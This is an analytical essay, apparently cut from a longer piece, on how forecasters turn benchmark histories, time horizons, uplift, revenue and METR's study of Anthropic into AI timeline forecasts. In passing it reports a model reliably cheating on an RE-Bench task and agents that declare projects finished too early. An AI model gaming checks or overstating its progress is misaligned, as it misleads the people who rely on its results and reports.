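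Epoch also calculates separate indexes for fields such as mathematics. For each one, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities from that field's scores alone. This shows whether a model is better at mathematics than its general score suggests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that every index is scaled to rise at the same overall pace, so the indexes don't show whether mathematics is progressing faster than other fields. To compare the fields' progress, a forecaster has to use the scores and solution dates of individual benchmarks.

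The size of a unit is also partly a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, although both are 15 points. Similarly, a rise of 14 points a year doesn't prove that AI has improved by the same amount each year, and a bend in the line could come from the scale. This is a serious problem for claims about acceleration, but less serious for predicting when a benchmark will be solved, because the forecaster converts the points back into a benchmark score.

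Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, because each benchmark contributes its own set of scores to the fit. In an extreme case, splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects would turn the original 38 benchmarks into 94, more than half of them parts of MMLU. A skill also gets extra weight when several benchmarks test nearly the same thing. Ho and colleagues' 38 include FrontierMath, GSM8K, a hard section of MATH and a practice version of an American mathematics contest. They acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and suggest giving more weight to the benchmarks that matter for the question at hand.

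The benchmarks could also all share a fault, because most have clear instructions and easily checked answers, which ordinary work rarely has. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that converting ECI scores into time horizons greatly exaggerates how long a research task AI can complete in practice. He cites OpenAI's data on its own work, where the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The data cover only five months at one company, but they concern the kind of work that many forecasts are about. A forecaster can accept the scale for predicting benchmark scores and still doubt what it implies about research.

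### Scoring each task separately

*BRIDGE* avoids some of these problems by working with individual tasks instead of average scores. It records whether each model succeeded or failed at each task and fits:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

This is the same curve, where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. Splitting a benchmark in two changes nothing, because each task still counts once. But benchmarks with more tasks count for more, so SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, outweighs METR's set, which has 170.

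BRIDGE converts a task's difficulty, b, into human working time using METR's estimates of how long people need for each of 170 tasks. The logarithm of human time rose nearly linearly with b (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by 2.26, so a task two units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about five hours.

The developers checked this conversion on two other benchmarks. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified have rough time labels, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the estimated times rose from one category to the next. These estimates matched the labels better than guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 based on the task descriptions. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and double the time taken by the first people to solve the task.

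The Cybench result looks better than it is because it leaves out the hardest tasks, which often determine when a benchmark reaches 90%. The developers used only tasks that at least one model had solved, because the method can't place a task reliably when every model fails. The R² was also only 0.45, so the estimates were much less useful for telling longer tasks from shorter ones.

Missing data seems to be less of a problem. The developers had results for 51% of the combinations of model and task. When they dropped a random half of these, the ranking of tasks by difficulty barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Real gaps aren't random, though, since researchers are more likely to run new models on new benchmarks.

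BRIDGE also found that success rates fell more gradually with task length on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, than on METR's tasks or SWE-bench Verified. Models may therefore take longer to go from 50% to 90% on a benchmark like GDPval than a forecaster would guess from programming benchmarks.

The two methods give different rates of progress. BRIDGE's task length doubles about every six months, so it grows 16-fold in two years, while Ho and colleagues' formula gives 58-fold growth over the same period. Both rely on METR's human times, so neither is a fully independent check on METR's trend. They also rank individual models differently. BRIDGE places Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch's index has Gemini 3 Pro ahead by three points, or nearly three months of progress. According to the BRIDGE paper, the choice of benchmarks probably explains the difference.

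## Turning benchmark histories into timeline forecasts

A forecaster who knows how fast models are improving can estimate when they will solve the next benchmark. Forecasting when AI will do all of a company's programming or research also requires an assumption about how benchmark scores relate to that work, because no benchmark contains it. People disagree about this assumption much more than they do about the scores.

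| Method | Starts from | Assumes | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale the remaining time | An old forecast and a pace multiplier | The target speeds up along with the benchmarks | A new date |
| Compare with the brain | The model size at which few-shot scores become near perfect | A model of that size can do the work if it gets the right training | An amount of compute |
| Extend the time horizon | The length of tasks that models complete | The trend continues, and some length is enough | The date of that length |
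| Add up the gaps | The date on which models top a research benchmark | The list of missing abilities is complete | That date plus a series of waits |
| Update by judgement | Surprises of every kind | The forecaster weighs them sensibly | A new probability |

### Scaling the remaining time

The forecaster who expected a benchmark to last eight years and saw a model solve it in two raised their estimate of the pace of progress to 1.48 times what they had expected. If they had thought a much more capable AI was 20 years away, their new estimate would be 20 / 1.48, or about 13.5 years. The 90% interval for the pace implies a wait of anywhere from five to 35 years.

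The calculation treats all 20 years as progress of the kind the benchmark measures. If only half of it is, the wait falls from 20 years to 10 / 1.48 + 10, or 16.8 years. If only a tenth is, the wait falls from 20 years to 19.4.

A forecaster may be unable to measure this share, but can write down an estimate before the benchmark is solved and then check it against other evidence, such as whether companies' spending on AI also grows faster than expected.

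### From near-perfect scores to the brain

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. Her main approach assumed that such a model would need roughly as much computing per second as a human brain. The compute needed for training then depends on how long the model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. A training example that takes a week needs about 600,000 times as much compute as one that takes a second.

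Finnveden related his projection of few-shot scores to this approach. He thought near-perfect scores would probably take 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute, which under his scaling law is enough for a model about 750 to 2,800 times as large. By the rough estimate mentioned earlier, the brain is perhaps a thousand times larger than GPT-3, which falls within that range.

That agreement covers only the version of Cotra's estimate that requires the least training compute. The questions in GPT-3's benchmarks take a person seconds or minutes, so near-perfect answers are little evidence that a model can run a project for months. One reply is that skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones, so developers might never need week-long training examples.

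Later events suggest they carry over only partly. Models passed 90% on MMLU, another set of short questions, around 2024, but AI companies still employ human researchers. Near-perfect scores on short questions seem to come years before the AI that Cotra was forecasting.

### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizon covers long tasks as well as short ones. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

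logit(p) = β ln(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, note that METR found the 80% horizon to be about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which makes β about 0.86. A model with a five-hour horizon then has:

- an 80% chance on a task that takes a person one hour
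- a 95% chance on a ten-minute task
- a 99% chance only on tasks of about a minute and a half

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days over the whole history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from the five-hour horizon of January 2026, models need about five doublings to reach a month of work (167 hours).

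| Doubling time | Half of month-long tasks | 80% of month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | December 2028 | April 2030 |
| 135 days | November 2027 | October 2028 |

It is harder to decide how long a horizon is enough. Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. Jurkovic thought this required an 80% horizon of about six weeks on METR's tasks. Lifland's central estimate was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

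They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. At that rate, models reach Jurkovic's six weeks around the end of 2028 and Lifland's ten years in spring 2031. (These dates leave out the extra time for making the AI fast and cheap.)

But both forecasters thought the doublings were quite likely to speed up (40% for Jurkovic and 45% for Lifland), because someone who can manage a one-month project already has most of the skills for a two-month one. In their model, each doubling then takes 10% less time than the last. Since the first takes 4.5 months, an endless series of doublings takes only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. With a constant doubling time, it would have reached only six weeks by then.

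More data would help settle this, but METR's current tasks are too short to provide it, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with them. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project still called the trend the best single piece of evidence on coding automation. By August, it was looking for alternatives, partly because it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### Benchmarks and gaps

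Lifland and Jurkovic's second method supported *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The method starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which a strong human solution scores 1.

They used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one in which a model could succeed by luck and one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which they thought was about what the best person could achieve in eight hours. A logistic curve with a ceiling of about 2 reached that score sometime in 2026.

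The checkable part of the forecast has held up fairly well. A logistic curve with the same ceiling, drawn through the records at the end of 2024 (about 0.6) and the end of 2025 (about 1.13), reaches 1.5 around October 2026.

A model that saturates RE-Bench still can't replace an engineer, so the second step is to list what it lacks. Lifland, Jurkovic and two professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 rate of progress. The table gives their median estimates.

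| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

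The sums understate the typical total, because a gap can exceed its median by much more than it can fall short of it. For example, Lifland's 80% interval for the third gap runs from 0.8 to 45 months. The lognormal distribution he used has a median of six months but a mean of about 21.

In the third step, AI shortens the remaining gaps by speeding up research. A programming error exaggerated this effect. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the intended formula gives about 1.9 halfway through, but the code gave about 3.1. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed that the error had moved the median by about nine months.

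Lifland had already moved this method's median forecast from December 2028 to March 2030 in May 2025 for other reasons, mostly to allow for diminishing returns to research effort. That 15-month shift is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 80% interval ran from 2026 to 2095.

The weakest part of the method is that most of the gap sizes are guesses. For the third gap, FutureSearch's median is six times Jurkovic's. Its forecasters pointed out that AI agents in RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. Nobody knew how much worse the agents would do on work that gives no score. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, but argue that there is too little evidence to avoid it. Listing the gaps does let critics dispute each estimate separately, which they can't do with a plain trend line.

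### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* gives dates for many intermediate events, so its writers can compare it with reality. In April 2026 they judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and in August at about 70–90%. They estimated that a pace of 75% would lead to an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% to one in early 2028.

A critic on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. The project itself estimated that uplift, or how much AI speeds up its developers' work, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

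The change from 65% to 70–90% is also hard to interpret because the project dropped some outdated benchmark and compute predictions from 2025 between the two assessments. To tell whether progress sped up, a forecaster has to grade the same list of predictions both times.

### Uplift and revenue

At the end of 2025, the project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. Its first version used time horizons to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. The August 2026 version added coding uplift and revenue as other ways to estimate this.

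Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers write software with AI than without it. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is around May 2028.

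The result depends heavily on current uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's estimates from a study of developers, as roughly a lower bound. Starting from that value would delay the forecast date by about two years.

The growth rate is no better established. Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25 for one model and at 4 for another about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of two months. But the first figure is a median for some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

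The revenue method extends a trend in which the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much such a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

All three approaches gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs and all three use the same model of how fast AI improves.

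### Updating by judgement

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also uses time horizons, but he combines them with his own experience with the models. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. After the release of GPT-5 that August, he lowered these to 15% and 45%.

He had thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by then. Progress in 2025 was faster than the historical average, but without the large jumps he had considered possible. He gave only a 25% chance that models would complete 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028, because the horizon would have to double every 96 days and he expected it to double every 170. Even then, he thought automating research engineering would probably take about two more years, and automating the rest of the research somewhat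 longer.

In spring 2026 he raised his probability for the end of 2028 to about 26%. Redwood Research describes the new models' scores, as well as experiments in which he had AI agents work on large software projects almost without help. The agents seemed to complete three to 12 months of useful work. The tasks were easy and cheap to check, so the agents could write their own tests and keep fixing whatever failed. He had expected the 50% horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed about 20 times as long.

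Greenblatt's odds of automation by 2029 went from 1:3 to about 1:6 and back to about 1:3, so the two revisions almost cancel out. He treated the evidence from early 2025 as half as likely with automation by 2029 as without it, and the later evidence as twice as likely.

Other people can't reproduce these numbers, and Greenblatt warns that his views aren't very stable. He had moved noticeably towards longer timelines in the week before he published. But judgement can use evidence that doesn't fit a formula, such as an agent's habit of declaring a project finished too early. He also states his predictions precisely enough to find out where he went wrong, as he did with the factor of four.

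### Whether scores carry over to real work

Lifland and Erdil disagree about how well benchmarks represent real work. The gaps in Lifland's table add up to a few years, while Erdil's timelines span several decades. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench has clear feedback and few tasks that run in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

Jurkovic tried to measure part of the gap using METR's tasks, some of which are messier than others. For tasks under an hour, the best success rate on the messier ones in early 2025 was 15 months behind that on the tidier ones. For longer tasks, it was seven months behind. This supports Lifland, but a test suite can include only tasks that somebody can score, so even its messier tasks may be tidy compared with ordinary work.

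In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published data from their own work. According to Naam, AI completed 80% of the Google tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent task length was 16 minutes after he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons estimated from general capability were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of this difference arises because METR times skilled programmers, while an expert in the task's field may be up to ten times faster. Removing the full factor of ten leaves a factor of three or four. That is close to Greenblatt's estimate that horizons on random tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

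The growth rate of real-world horizons affects the delay more than the size of the gap does. A 33-fold gap is a delay of less than two years if real-world horizons double every 4.5 months, but five years and growing if they double once a year. The slow growth in OpenAI's data supports the sceptics, but engineers may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

Revenue is hard for sceptics to explain away, because customers pay for results, not benchmark scores. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, when many forecasters had expected it to double or triple. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue within nine months of its release. These revenues are good evidence that AI is useful, but a tool can be worth billions even if people still do the parts of the job that it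 can't.

Engineers' work also shows signs of change. Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding project, and had language models estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In spring 2025, 2% of the contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, and a year later 8% did. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since people without AI would have built less or built it differently.

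### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on automated research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

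Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

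METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). However, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. He also argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

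Employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet overall progress only doubled. This is probably both because people greatly overestimate their own productivity and because most of the gain is lost while they wait for experiments and computing power. A forecast based on staff surveys should therefore allow for a much smaller increase in the pace of research than in reported productivity.

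Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

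The study doesn't settle the dispute between Lifland and Erdil either, because METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks and its main measurement comes from benchmarks.

### How forecasts responded

The study had a large effect on the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, or 1 plus 80% of a 0.9 increase. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up for the year, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3.

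They then forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, comparing several methods. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
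| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

These results are closely correlated because most of them depend on data from one company over about a year. A flaw in that data would move those results in the same direction. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as METR found across all developers, 80% of the increase gives an AI speed-up of only 1.3. The forecasters also found that the last method gives a later date if they require the speed-up in May to have been 1.2, since the model usually reaches 1.7 through faster growth.

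All the project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that people who greatly revised their timelines because of METR's study should have made most of that change months earlier, since the AI companies had been reporting similar things.

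Other groups have much later medians. The table shows the latest figures for each milestone, with some earlier ones for comparison.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, previously about 2030 |
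| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Spring 2026 | Cotra | AI research parity | Early 2030 |
| Spring 2026 | Greenblatt | AI research parity | Early 2031 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI | October 2032 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047 |
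| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 |

Research parity means a company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is much more demanding, because it requires the AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The institute's medians are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

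Not every forecast moved earlier as models solved more benchmarks. The older Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI, quoted near the start, had a median of April 2027. By July 2026 the median had moved 16 months later. This shift may be weak evidence about progress in general, because the question requires one system to pass a particular set of tests, and developers have no strong reason to attempt them.

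Lifland's medians also moved in both directions. His date for an AI that can take over coding went from 2030 to early 2032 and back to mid-2030, although the definition changed slightly. Someone who saw only his 2026 revisions would think his timelines always get shorter.

### Why medians stay decades apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows that little of the disagreement about timelines is about benchmarks. Its median dates for models completing 80% of software tasks of eight hours or more are 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, about 20 years before its median dates for AGI. In 2025, Lifland's medians put the arrival of a superhuman coder about three and a half years after the saturation of RE-Bench, even at the 2024 rate of progress.

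Part of this difference arises because the forecasts use different milestones. An AI that can do all the coding at an AI company may still be a poor lawyer or manager. But it could help build an AI that is good at those jobs, and forecasters also disagree about how much faster research will become.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. The first column gives the distance to a milestone in years of progress at the old pace. The other columns give the time needed to reach it if the pace doesn't change, if the pace stays at 1.7 times the old one, and if the pace starts at 1.7 times the old one and doubles every year.

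| Distance | Old pace | Steady 1.7 | 1.7, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 5.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 30 years | 30 years | 17.6 years | 3.7 years |

If the remaining distance would take 10 years to cover at the current pace, tripling it adds 20 years if the pace stays constant, but only 17 months if the pace doubles every year. So if benchmarks leave out a lot of real work, that hardly matters to a forecaster who expects research to keep accelerating, but it matters a great deal to one who expects a steady pace.

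This also explains why the two sides seldom move closer together when another benchmark is solved early. The early date shortens the part of the wait that they already agree about. They would learn more about the rest from data on how AI performs in ordinary work at the companies that build it, but so far OpenAI has published less than a year of such data, and Google has published data for only one period.
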